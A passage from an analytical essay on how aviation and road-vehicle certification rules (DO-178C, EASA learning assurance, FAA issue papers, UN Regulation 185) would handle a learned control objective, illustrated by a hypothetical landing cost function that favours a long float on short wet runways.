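| B | Also, the tests produce every outcome of every decision; independent people check more of the work |
| A | Also, the tests show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome; independent people check still more |

Structural coverage is the share of the code that the tests exercise. Suppose the code starts the flare if the aircraft is below 50 feet and its wheels are down. One test with both conditions true runs the flare statement. Level B requires decision coverage, which also needs a test in which the flare doesn't start. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, as *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) explains. This decision then needs three tests: both conditions true, only the height condition false, and only the wheels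 condition false.

Rushby suggests that this last measure has three purposes. It makes testing thorough, exposes code that can't be traced to any requirement, and forces developers to write detailed requirements, because tests written from vague ones wouldn't reach every branch.

### A landing function with three weights

Consider a hypothetical function that scores each possible landing by its cost,

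$$C = w_s S + w_v V + w_a A.$$

$S$ adds up abrupt changes in acceleration, so a smooth landing has a low $S$. $V$ adds up the aircraft's speed while it is below 50 feet, and $A$ adds up its acceleration. Test pilots compared pairs of simulated landings, all on long dry runways, and engineers fitted the weights to the pilots' choices. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.5 for smoothness, 0.2 for speed near the ground and 0.3 for acceleration.

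The system requirements limit the sink rate at touchdown to 180 feet per minute and the touchdown point to 1,500 feet past the start of the runway. A pilot monitors the landing and can take over. Suppose the safety assessment therefore classifies the worst effect of a failure as hazardous, which makes the function's software Level B.

The aircraft now approaches a short wet runway, and two landings are possible. Both meet the limit on sink rate.

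| | $S$ | $V$ | $A$ | Cost | Touchdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm landing | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.9 | 900 feet |
| Long float | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4.3 | 1,450 feet |

The float keeps the aircraft fast and low for longer, so its speed penalty is higher, but its smoothness more than offsets this, and the function scores the float above the firm landing. The test pilots would have preferred the firm landing on this short, wet runway, but the engineers never asked them about such a case.

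### Weights on board as parameter data

If the aircraft's computer plans each landing in flight, the weights can be a parameter data item, a file that influences what the software does without changing the program.

Developers can meet most DO-178C objectives for the program itself. They can write the formula as a high-level requirement, trace it to a few lines of code, and check the results against a hand calculation. Coverage of those lines is easy to achieve but provides little evidence that the weights are correct, because a single landing runs every line even if someone typed 5 instead of 0.5. The hand calculation would catch that typo, but it couldn't show that 0.5 was the right weight.

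The file also has to be correct and complete. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, point out that developers must therefore verify all program behaviour that results from its contents. They consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for large neural networks. By this standard, three weights look easy to verify and a reward tree with 17 leaves looks manageable, but verifying the five networks that scored the drone's loops would not be feasible.

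But even three weights can be hard to verify in a planner. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the firm landing would cost 4.5 and the float 4.8, so the planner would choose the firm landing. Moving 0.1 from one weight to another shifts the touchdown point by 550 feet. Developers would have to find where such switches occur across many combinations of wind, speed and runway. As with the soft landings discussed earlier, the pilots' choices on long dry runways may fit both sets of weights.

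### Learned weights as derived requirements

The weights are harder to trace than the formula. A high-level requirement that sets the smoothness weight to 0.5 has no parent requirement, since the system requirements mention only the sink rate and the touchdown point. The number came from the pilots' comparisons, which are data rather than a requirement.

Under DO-178C, this is a derived requirement, one that emerges during software development and doesn't trace directly to a higher-level requirement. Developers may keep it, but they have to pass it to the engineers responsible for the system, including those who assess safety. These engineers consider how it could affect the aircraft and can change the system requirements or the software level in response.

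For the landing function, this is the best chance in the process to catch the mistake. A safety engineer who simulated landings on short wet runways would see the float and could add a requirement to stop with 1,000 feet to spare. But the engineer has to think to simulate such a runway. Also, because the purpose of the review is to find harm, weights that only made landings less comfortable than the pilots wanted could pass.

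Which team fits the weights affects which review they get. If the software team fits them, they are derived requirements and get the safety review for derived software requirements. If the system team fits them first, they are system requirements, which the software team only has to implement and the system team has to validate under ARP4754B. A manufacturer that takes the second route could lose the safety review without gaining much, unless the system team has a good method for validating a fitted weight.

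### Correct code for the wrong objective

DO-178C takes the system requirements as given and is meant to ensure that developers implement them correctly. Holloway and Graydon warn that developers who follow the standard may implement bad requirements well. They also found no specific objective in the standard for showing that high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) includes a typical compliance record, which lists seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements and marks each as 100 percent fulfilled. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace to them, be accurate and consistent, be verifiable, conform to the project's standards, and suit the computer that will run the software, and the algorithms must be accurate.

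The landing function could satisfy nearly all of this. Its formula is unambiguous, its arithmetic is accurate, and both landings meet the system requirements. Only the weights don't trace to a higher-level requirement, and the rules for derived requirements allow for that. The software could pass every test and still select the landing that floats on a short, wet runway.

This is also where Rushby thinks the process is weakest. From incident reports and anecdotal evidence, he concludes that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He especially suspects the step from system requirements to software requirements. The evidence stops in 2011 and covers only problems that reached service, because companies don't publish data on the errors they catch earlier. Even so, it suggests a learned objective would add uncertainty where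 the process already has the most trouble.

A defender of DO-178C could reply that it was never meant to choose the right requirements. Holloway and Graydon accept that correct software can count as safe software in aviation, provided that a separate safety process has produced requirements that cover everything safety needs. For the landing function, the hard question of whether the requirements are right therefore falls to ARP4754B, under which validation means checking that a requirement is correct and complete. An engineer can check a sink-rate limit against what the landing gear and the passengers can tolerate, but has no similar way to check a smoothness weight of 0.5.

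An alternative is to validate the data behind the weights. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) discuss a runway detector that learns from millions of images because nobody can describe every view of a runway in words. In their account, the images complete the requirements, so engineers have to define the operating conditions and show that the images represent them. Pilots' comparisons serve a similar purpose for the landing function. An engineer who listed the function's operating conditions would notice that every comparison came from a long, dry runway. DO-178C has no objective for checking such data, which is one reason aviation authorities have been developing separate guidance for machine learning.

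### An objective used only for training

If the engineers use the objective to train a policy in a simulator and install only the policy, DO-178C applies to the policy. The objective becomes part of the development environment, along with the simulator and the training program. Even a small neural network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs contains 4,994 learned numbers, none of which is the weight on smoothness.

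Dmitriev and colleagues worked out how a trained network could meet every objective at Level D. In their approach, engineers write ordinary requirements in words and train the network as part of system development. They then give the network to the software developers as low-level requirements, since its arithmetic specifies exactly what to code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace or review the learned parameters. The analysis covers only supervised learning, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning would need further justification.

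The landing policy is Level B, where this solution no longer works. Developers would have to review the low-level requirements for accuracy and consistency, trace them to the high-level ones, and show that the tests cover them. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that developers can't do this because the learned parameters come from data instead of physics or requirements, and engineers can't isolate any one parameter's effect on the output.

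*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives as another reason that a trained network may produce different outputs for the same input. This doesn't apply to the policy here, because its learned parameters no longer change. Durand and colleagues note that their models always give the same output for the same input. Testers can therefore repeat a landing exactly, but they still can't tell which requirement a particular parameter implements.

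Structural coverage, by contrast, is too easy to achieve. The code for a network mostly multiplies and adds, and every input passes through all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can produce 100 percent coverage. A test of one calm landing could therefore exercise all the policy's code without showing how the policy handles a gust.

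Coverage of a network serves at most one of the three purposes Rushby describes, since it could still expose leftover code that never runs. It wouldn't make the testing thorough, and because the code has so few branches, it wouldn't force anyone to write detailed requirements. Unintended behaviour would be in the learned parameters, which coverage doesn't measure.

### Qualifying the training program

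Because the policy is hard to verify directly, a manufacturer might want to rely on the training program instead. DO-330 puts a tool in its most demanding category if the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, since the tool could insert an error into that software. Developers don't have to qualify such a tool if they check its output fully. Rushby notes that compilers are usually unqualified, which is one reason developers test the finished program extensively. At Level B, developers can't check a network's learned numbers in the same way.

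Tool qualification would examine the landing objective less closely than it is examined as part of the onboard software. Qualification checks a tool against its operational requirements, which state what its users need it to do. If users need a training program to find a policy with a low cost $C$, a program that reliably does so meets that requirement, whatever the weights in $C$ are.

The rules for derived requirements also differ. According to Holloway and Graydon, developers send derived software requirements to the safety assessment but check derived tool requirements only for their effect on the tool's operational requirements. If a manufacturer treated the three weights as a setting of the training program, a safety engineer might never see them. This difference is hard to justify, because the weights would influence every landing either way.

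### Attempts to approve trained networks

The FAA has approved a method for Collins Aerospace to show that one airborne function containing a network complies with FAA rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the function, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and uses a compact network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, and the approved method is specific to it. The network is only a small part of the software, but it still had to meet the usual standard of rigour.

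Engineers could use part of this design for the landing policy. They could run the planner on the ground for many situations, record its choices, and train a network to copy them. They could then measure how often the network's choices differ from the planner's. That would make the policy easier to verify, but an accurate copy would choose the float on the short wet runway, as the planner does.

Researchers have also tried to get from Level D to Level C. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) studies how a system's architecture could compensate for a network's shortcomings. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies this idea by using two dissimilar networks to read airport signs. Each sign has a correct reading, so if the networks differ enough, a disagreement between them can reveal a mistake. But two landing policies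 trained on the same objective would tend to agree even where the objective was wrong.

Durand and colleagues propose defining the operating conditions, setting an acceptable probability of failure, and estimating the actual probability from tests, without analyzing the inside of the network. The limit for a hazardous failure is about $10^{-7}$, so simple random testing would take about 30 million landings without a failure to give 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below it. They use a method that concentrates on informative cases and needs far fewer landings.

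This approach suits a trained policy better than tracing does, but someone has to define failure first. If failure means touching down beyond 1,500 feet, a landing that floats to 1,450 feet counts as a success.

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds checks of the data, the model and its users to the Level D process. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 60 means insufficient assurance. A trial on a system that identifies vehicles from the air found weaknesses, including poorer performance on noisy images and no structured process for updates after approval.

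However, the overall score is itself a weighted sum whose weights people must choose, so a strong result in one area can hide a weak one in another. The method also calls for minimal validation of simple linear models because they are easy to interpret. The landing objective is a linear formula with three weights, but its main problem is that it needs more validation.

### An objective that scores test flights

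Engineers could also use the pilots' weights only to judge landings flown by a conventional controller. The objective would then be neither installed on the aircraft nor used in training.

The engineers might write a requirement that no landing may have a total cost above 5. This is easy to test and to trace to a system requirement that pilots find landings acceptable. But because comparisons don't establish a pass mark, the engineers would have to get the limit of 5 from another source, such as pilots' ratings. A single total also lets a good score on one quantity offset a bad score on another. A landing with scores of 1 for smoothness, 1 for speed and 14 for acceleration would have a total cost of 4.9 and pass, even if the acceleration felt violent. Separate limits on each quantity would prevent this but reduce the role of the learned weights.

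Alternatively, a program could use the objective to score thousands of simulated landings and flag the bad ones. Such a program is a verification tool, which can miss an error but can't put one into the aircraft. DO-330 normally places these tools in its least demanding category. If the manufacturer also used the scores to justify cutting other checks, such as evaluation flights by test pilots, the tool would need a higher level of qualification for Level B software.

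At that higher level, developers must show that the tool's operational requirements are complete and accurate, and validate that the tool meets the needs of the process it supports. A reviewer might accept proof that the program adds up the penalties correctly, but a stricter one could ask whether it flags the landings that test pilots would reject. Answering that would mean showing pilots a sample of the landings that passed. If the sample included landings on short wet runways, the pilots would probably object to the float.

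The check would be much weaker if engineers had also used the same objective to train the controller. A policy trained to minimise $C$ should score well on $C$, so a good result would mainly show that the training had worked. Engineers could instead score the controller with a second objective, fitted to another group of pilots' choices. But if that group had also seen only long dry runways, the second objective could give the same float a good score.

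## EASA and FAA rules for machine learning

DO-178C does not require anyone to check whether pilots compared landings only on long, dry runways. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drafted guidance on machine learning that includes checks on the training data, which could reveal such a gap in the data. The FAA has instead developed its methods through individual applications. Both authorities began with functions that have a checkable right answer, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Their methods are harder to apply to a pilot's preference between two safe landings, because it has no such answer.

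### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls its method learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, this is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise to inputs outside its training data and be robust to noise and unusual conditions. As in conventional development assurance, someone must first supply the right requirements.

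Because developers can't trace a machine-learning component's fitted parameters to requirements, EASA has them declare an operational design domain (the conditions in which the component is built to work) and show that it performs well there. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, the agency treats this declared domain as a proxy for traceability.

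Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down one side and verification running up the other. EASA and the Zurich start-up Daedalean studied how to adapt the process to neural networks, and added a second V to make a W. For a landing objective installed on the aircraft, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and declare its domain, say wet or dry runways between 5,000 and 12,000 feet long.
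2. They collect pilots' comparisons from across that domain, check them, and divide them into three sets. One is for fitting the weights, one for choosing between versions of the model, and one for the final test.
3. They fit the weights.
4. They test the fitted objective on the comparisons they kept back. This completes the first V.
5. They turn the objective into flight software under DO-178C, and check that it still gives the same scores.
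6. They test the whole landing system against its own requirements, which completes the second V.

In step 1, the engineers would have to either include short wet runways and collect comparisons from them, or exclude them and prevent the function from operating there.

### Objectives for data, training and generalisation

EASA divides learning assurance into numbered tasks, which it also calls objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main ones for data management (DM) and learning management (LM). These tasks would examine different things depending on whether engineers install the learned control objective itself or only a policy trained on it. EASA designed the tasks mainly for supervised learning, so the last column applies them to a case they were not written for.

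| EASA's tasks | Control objective installed on board | Only a trained policy installed |
|---|---|---|
| Check data quality and coverage (DM-07, DM-08) | Examines the pilots' comparisons | Examines the policy's training situations, but perhaps not the comparisons |
| Define performance measures and test on independent data (LM-02, LM-05) | Measures how well the objective predicts new choices | Measures how well the policy lands |
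| Put a numerical limit on errors with new inputs (LM-04) | Limits the share of choices predicted wrongly | Limits the share of landings that miss their targets |
| Identify the training environment, and qualify it if relying on it (LM-03) | Covers the fitting program | Covers the simulator and training program |
| Show that conversion for the aircraft doesn't degrade the model (LM-06) | Checks that the scores stay the same | Checks that the control actions stay the same |

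The data tasks would add the most to DO-178C. Developers have to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, then verify their data against that definition. They can do this for runway images because a runway is either in the picture or not. But if one captain prefers the firm landing and another prefers the float, neither label is incorrect. Developers could still check that each pilot understood the question and gives the same answer when asked again.

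Data can also cover all the specified operating conditions without including the right pilots. For example, comparisons from four test pilots at one company could fully cover a domain defined by runway length, wind and weather, but those pilots' preferences might differ from those of airline crews.

The performance tasks raise a different difficulty. The reward trees for fast jets showed that predicting pilots' choices well isn't the same as producing good flying, so engineers would need to test both the objective's predictions and the landings it produces.

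For the limit on errors, EASA expects a mix of testing and theory. One simple way to calculate a limit is Hoeffding's inequality. If developers test a finished model on $n$ independent comparisons, then with probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the landing objective mispredicts 100 of 1,000 new comparisons, its true error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, at most 10 + 3.9 = 13.9 percent. Reducing the margin from 3.9 percentage points to 1 would take about 15,000 comparisons, or more than 160 hours of a pilot's time at 40 seconds per comparison.

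This limit applies only if the landings in service have the same mix of conditions as those in the test. Even then, it can hide the float. If 2 percent of landings take place on short wet runways, getting every one of them wrong adds only 2 percentage points to an objective's error rate. Developers could calculate a separate limit for those runways, but a test with 1,000 comparisons would include only about 20 from such landings, and the margin for 20 comparisons is 27 percentage points. They would need many more comparisons from the rare conditions than a representative sample contains.

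These tasks examine the control objective less directly if the manufacturer installs only a trained policy. EASA expects developers to qualify the training environment if they want credit for it, but prefers them to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. That makes sense when the finished model has clear requirements. But a policy can meet its requirements and still float when landing on short, wet runways, and reviewers might never examine the objective weights that caused this.

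Documentation would help somewhat. EASA wants developers to record the whole process, from data collection to the final model, so an investigator could trace an unexpectedly long landing back to the pilots' comparisons. It also wants engineers and certifiers to be able to understand how a model produces its results, which could favour readable objectives, such as reward trees, even where they predict slightly less well.

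In a conference paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, which is much the same rule as in DO-330. If test pilots used a control objective to score test flights but reviewed only the landings with poor scores, the manufacturer would be relying on the objective to find the bad landings, and EASA would want the objective qualified in proportion to the risk.

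### What EASA's guidance covers

EASA sorts applications into AI levels according to the role people play. These are separate from the development assurance levels A to E. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person, for example by suggesting a touchdown point. At Level 2, it cooperates with people and can act automatically under their oversight, as the landing function does with a pilot ready to take over. At Level 3, advanced automation operates with little or no human intervention.

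| Document | Scope | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published as non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | General rules for AI Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses were pending in September |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
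| Joint standard ED-324 / ARP6983 | Supervised learning, up to assurance level C | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning study for the joint standard | Gaps in the standard | Draft, due on 30 June 2027 |

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sets out a plan to start with guidance and then move to formal rules. In Issue 02, EASA tells applicants what it is likely to expect and says it may refer to this material in individual certification projects, but it leaves much of the method to them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* says it is still an open question how applicants should meet the objectives, because EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes.

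Issue 02 applies its guidance to examples such as visual landing guidance, predicting an aircraft's climb rate, and finding damage in X-ray images. Engineers can check these outputs against a surveyed runway, a recorded climb or an inspection of the part. Issue 02's definition of AI, taken from the EU's 2021 proposal for its AI Act, refers to "human-defined objectives". A preference-learned objective only partly fits that description, because people choose the features and make the comparisons, but an algorithm sets the weights. According to mefby, Issue 03 uses the definition from the later AI Act, in which the system infers its outputs "for some objective".

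EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of its guidance, which came out two years before EASA extended that guidance to reinforcement learning. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation. A manufacturer planning an automatic landing function therefore doesn't yet know exactly what the binding requirements will be.

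Engineers often use reinforcement learning to turn a control objective into a policy. In 2024, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology argued that existing rules offered no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning in air transport. EASA (2026) addressed it in Proposed Issue 03, the last concept paper in its roadmap. According to mefby, EASA now considers training scenarios as well as training data, and expects evidence that they are correct, complete and representative.

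Representative scenarios would help ensure that a policy has been trained on wet runways before it lands on one in service, but they can't correct a wrong control objective. If the objective rewards floating on short wet runways, adding more of those runways to the simulator gives the policy more training in floating. Reviewers would have to examine the objective separately, for instance by asking pilots about the landings it scores highest.

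Researchers have started to adapt existing safety arguments to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components (2025)* extends AMLAS, an assurance method from the University of York, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. Both requirements are easy to define. An argument for a landing policy would also have to justify its balance between a soft touchdown and the length of runway used.

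### The two highest assurance levels

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the component enters service, and will not accept learned components at assurance Level A or B. The landing function is Level B, so it is excluded for now. EASA also won't lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

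According to mefby, EASA proposes in Issue 03 to let a system that makes operations safer overall move down one assurance level if a special board approves. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum level. A manufacturer with good evidence that its landing function prevented runway overruns might therefore argue for Level C instead of B. Evidence of softer touchdowns wouldn't help, although the function may have learned from the pilots' comparisons to make touchdowns softer.

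### A joint standard still in draft

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C for software, and industry committees are writing a counterpart for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented at an FAA meeting, describes a draft limited to systems that use supervised learning and finish training before deployment. The draft covers only assurance level C or below, so developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment calls for a higher level.

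SAE International's first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. At that point the committees planned to publish in June 2026, but the page of EUROCAE's working group WG-114 now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The committees plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue and have scheduled a study of gaps in the first for June 2027.

Fitting a control objective to a fixed batch of comparisons is supervised learning, so the first issue could apply to an installed objective at Level C or D. In the draft process that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, developers validate the requirements for the learned component. If the requirement were "predict at least 90 percent of the pilots' choices", this would be the time to ask whether imitating those pilots is a suitable aim.

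The SAE and EUROCAE presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. This works for a runway detector, since failing to see a runway is both an error and a hazard. A preference-learned objective, however, can match the pilots perfectly and still be unsafe if they all share a bad habit. It can also be safe despite disagreeing with them about how soft a landing feels.

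### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA's work on machine learning began with a real product. After technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, the agency published a roadmap in 2024. In it, the FAA favours using existing approval methods where they still work and starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. It also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA will begin with learned systems, so it could consider an objective with fixed weights, but not one that refits itself to each pilot's choices during flights.

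Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, whose approved method the previous section mentioned, came through a procedure for questions that existing rules don't settle. The FAA records each such question, and eventually the agreed answer, in an issue paper. Collins began by submitting a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- **Design and use:** the network's structure, its intended function and the conditions in which it would operate.
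- **Training:** where the data came from, how Collins selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings it used.
- **Performance:** test results showing that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough and met the requirements for an advisory function.

Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness rules. The resulting issue paper applies to several technical standard orders. The function is Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

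The network replaced an existing algorithm, so engineers could treat the algorithm's output as the correct answer. If the algorithm recommends 37,000 feet for a given weight and wind, and the network recommends 35,000, the network is off by 2,000 feet. Engineers can repeat the comparison for as many flights as they like without asking a pilot. Collins could justify the network without having to justify again the criteria the algorithm's designers had used to compare altitudes.

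An objective fitted to pilots' comparisons has no such reference. Developers can therefore follow the Collins case when documenting data, training and tests, but not when showing that a preference is right.

### The FAA's measures applied to the landing function

Bezzecchi and colleagues also list the characteristics of a trained model that the FAA expects applicants to turn into requirements. They include the model's precision (how closely its output agrees with the expected output), its expected error and the statistical confidence in its results. Applied to the landing function, three of the FAA's terms give quite different results:

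- **Data completeness** requires modelling data across the whole range of valid inputs. If that range included short wet runways, the missing comparisons would be easy to find.
- **Sensitivity** measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. If a one-knot change in the wind made the planner switch from the firm landing to the float, a sensitivity test could reveal it.
- **Behaviour** includes everything the model does. The FAA calls its output intended if the input is inside the operational design domain, and unintended if the input is outside it. On that definition, a float on a short wet runway inside the domain counts as intended behaviour, although the pilots would have rejected it.

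Precision is also difficult because the expected output has to come from the modelling data, which for comparisons means the pilots' choices. A requirement for 95 percent precision may be impossible to meet if the same pilots change their minds on one pair in ten. A manufacturer would need to measure that inconsistency before agreeing a figure with the FAA.

### Two ways to develop the rules

Under EASA's approach, manufacturers learn what the authority wants before they spend years on a design. Common objectives also make it harder for an applicant to omit an inconvenient subject, such as how representative the data are. But EASA has to write rules for techniques it has little experience certifying, and the rules may not suit data such as pilots' preferences.

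Case-by-case agreements allow the FAA to tailor the evidence it requires to each function and learn from a real application before it writes general rules. Starting with a system that only advises also limits the harm if the method proves inadequate. But one successful case gives the next manufacturer little guidance if that manufacturer's function is more critical or lacks a reference algorithm. Case-by-case agreements could also leave similar products with different requirements.

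The two agencies' approaches partly overlap, because EASA also handles early applications individually, through special conditions, and the FAA wants industry standards to follow. They disagree more clearly about ED-324. EASA worries that it may arrive too late to support the new European rules, while the FAA thinks it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model.

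The FAA's criticism is reasonable, since developers can follow a careful process and still produce a bad landing function. But tests of the finished model will miss the same fault if they only measure whether the aircraft touches down within 1,500 feet. A preference-learned objective needs both process checks, which are more likely to reveal that the pilots never saw a short wet runway, and tests on such runways, which are more likely to reveal the float.

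Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that separate approval processes would duplicate work and could make machine learning too expensive to use. Their employers would benefit from a single process, but the concern is plausible for products sold on both sides of the Atlantic. In June 2026, Ryan reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that leaders of the two agencies would regularly review their work on certification and flight-deck automation.

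A manufacturer could first try a preference-learned objective in an advisory system like Collins's, such as a display that suggests a touchdown point and leaves the landing to the pilot. If the safety assessment assigned the system Level C or D, a fixed objective would fit both EASA's initial limits and the scope of the draft standard. The manufacturer would still have to persuade the authority that a suggestion is good if it matches the preferences of a particular group of pilots, whereas Collins could use its old algorithm as the standard.

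## Road vehicle approval and the standard of the careful driver

Road vehicle authorities can judge an automated car against a careful and competent human driver, a benchmark that aviation authorities lack for a landing function. A car does not meet this standard just by driving as most drivers do or as passengers like, so authorities can use it to show that a learned control objective is wrong even when the objective fits its data perfectly.

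### Who approves a vehicle

In Europe and many other places, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The manufacturer submits documents and a sample vehicle, a technical service tests the vehicle, and the approval covers every vehicle built to that design. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise one another's approvals.

Unlike a new airliner, which needs the FAA's approval before it enters service, a new American car needs no approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA usually intervenes afterwards, for instance by ordering a recall.

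Federal law requires motor vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). None of these standards yet covers automated driving as such. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is the version for countries that use the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is the version for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. Each of these countries decides whether to put it into national law, and Sidley thinks the United States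 almost certainly won't.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) reported a shorter wait of about a month.

A manufacturer will have to provide four main things:

- **A safety management system**, meaning company procedures for managing safety from development until after the vehicles are on the road, with regular audits.
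- **A safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Tests** in simulation, on a track and on public roads.
- **In-service monitoring and reporting**, so that authorities hear about dangerous events and the manufacturer learns from them.

For example, a safety case might claim that the car always leaves enough room to stop. The manufacturer would have to support this with an analysis of the brakes, simulations of sudden stops, track tests and recordings from real traffic. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on such arguments and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page of session reports.

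The draft clauses that Sidley describes govern how a vehicle behaves, for example by requiring that driving "shall not cause a collision". They set no numerical performance limits, require no particular technology, and do not address the objective the vehicle optimises. An authority could still examine that objective through the safety case, because it can demand audits and further tests. But if a manufacturer based its safety case entirely on how the car drives, reviewers might never see the learned weights.

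In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has proposed that companies manage AI through organisational processes covering their data and model development. The group's mandate calls for technology-neutral, performance-based rules, with draft amendments due by January 2029, so a clause about learned objectives seems unlikely soon.

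### The careful and competent driver

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the careful driver benchmark into statute. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles and take it into account when they assess a vehicle. They must write the principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads will be safer with them than without them. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

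British courts already judge human drivers in a similar way. A person commits careless driving if they drive below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and it is no defence that most drivers do the same. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, even though she was doing her best. If eight in ten drivers on a motorway follow too closely, all eight fall short, but averaging recorded driving would mean treating them as good examples, along with anyone who was tired or distracted. A passenger's preference is an even weaker guide to the standard, because the standard also protects people outside the car.

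The benchmark is weak because nobody has fully defined it. The UN regulation uses much the same phrase, and proposed guidance on the regulation asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal, they may compare the system with a model of a reference driver or define how such a driver behaves, and neither approach is presumed better. Manufacturers who use data from real drivers should select and interpret them appropriately. Removing tailgaters from the data would help, but engineers would first have to decide which gaps are too short, and they can't work that out from the recordings.

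An older regulation, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), defines the benchmark precisely. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation includes two driver models for separating crashes a system should prevent from those it can't be expected to prevent.

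The regulation also gives a formula for a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 40. The limit is then 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. Testers can check this without knowing anything about the car's objective.

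### A gap that passengers like

Following distance on a motorway shows how a learned weight can fail the standard. Suppose engineers give each time gap $t$, in seconds, the cost

$$C(t) = a\,t + \frac{b}{t}.$$

The weight $a$ penalises long gaps, which make it easier for other cars to cut in, and $b$ penalises being close to the car ahead. The cost is lowest when $t = \sqrt{b/a}$.

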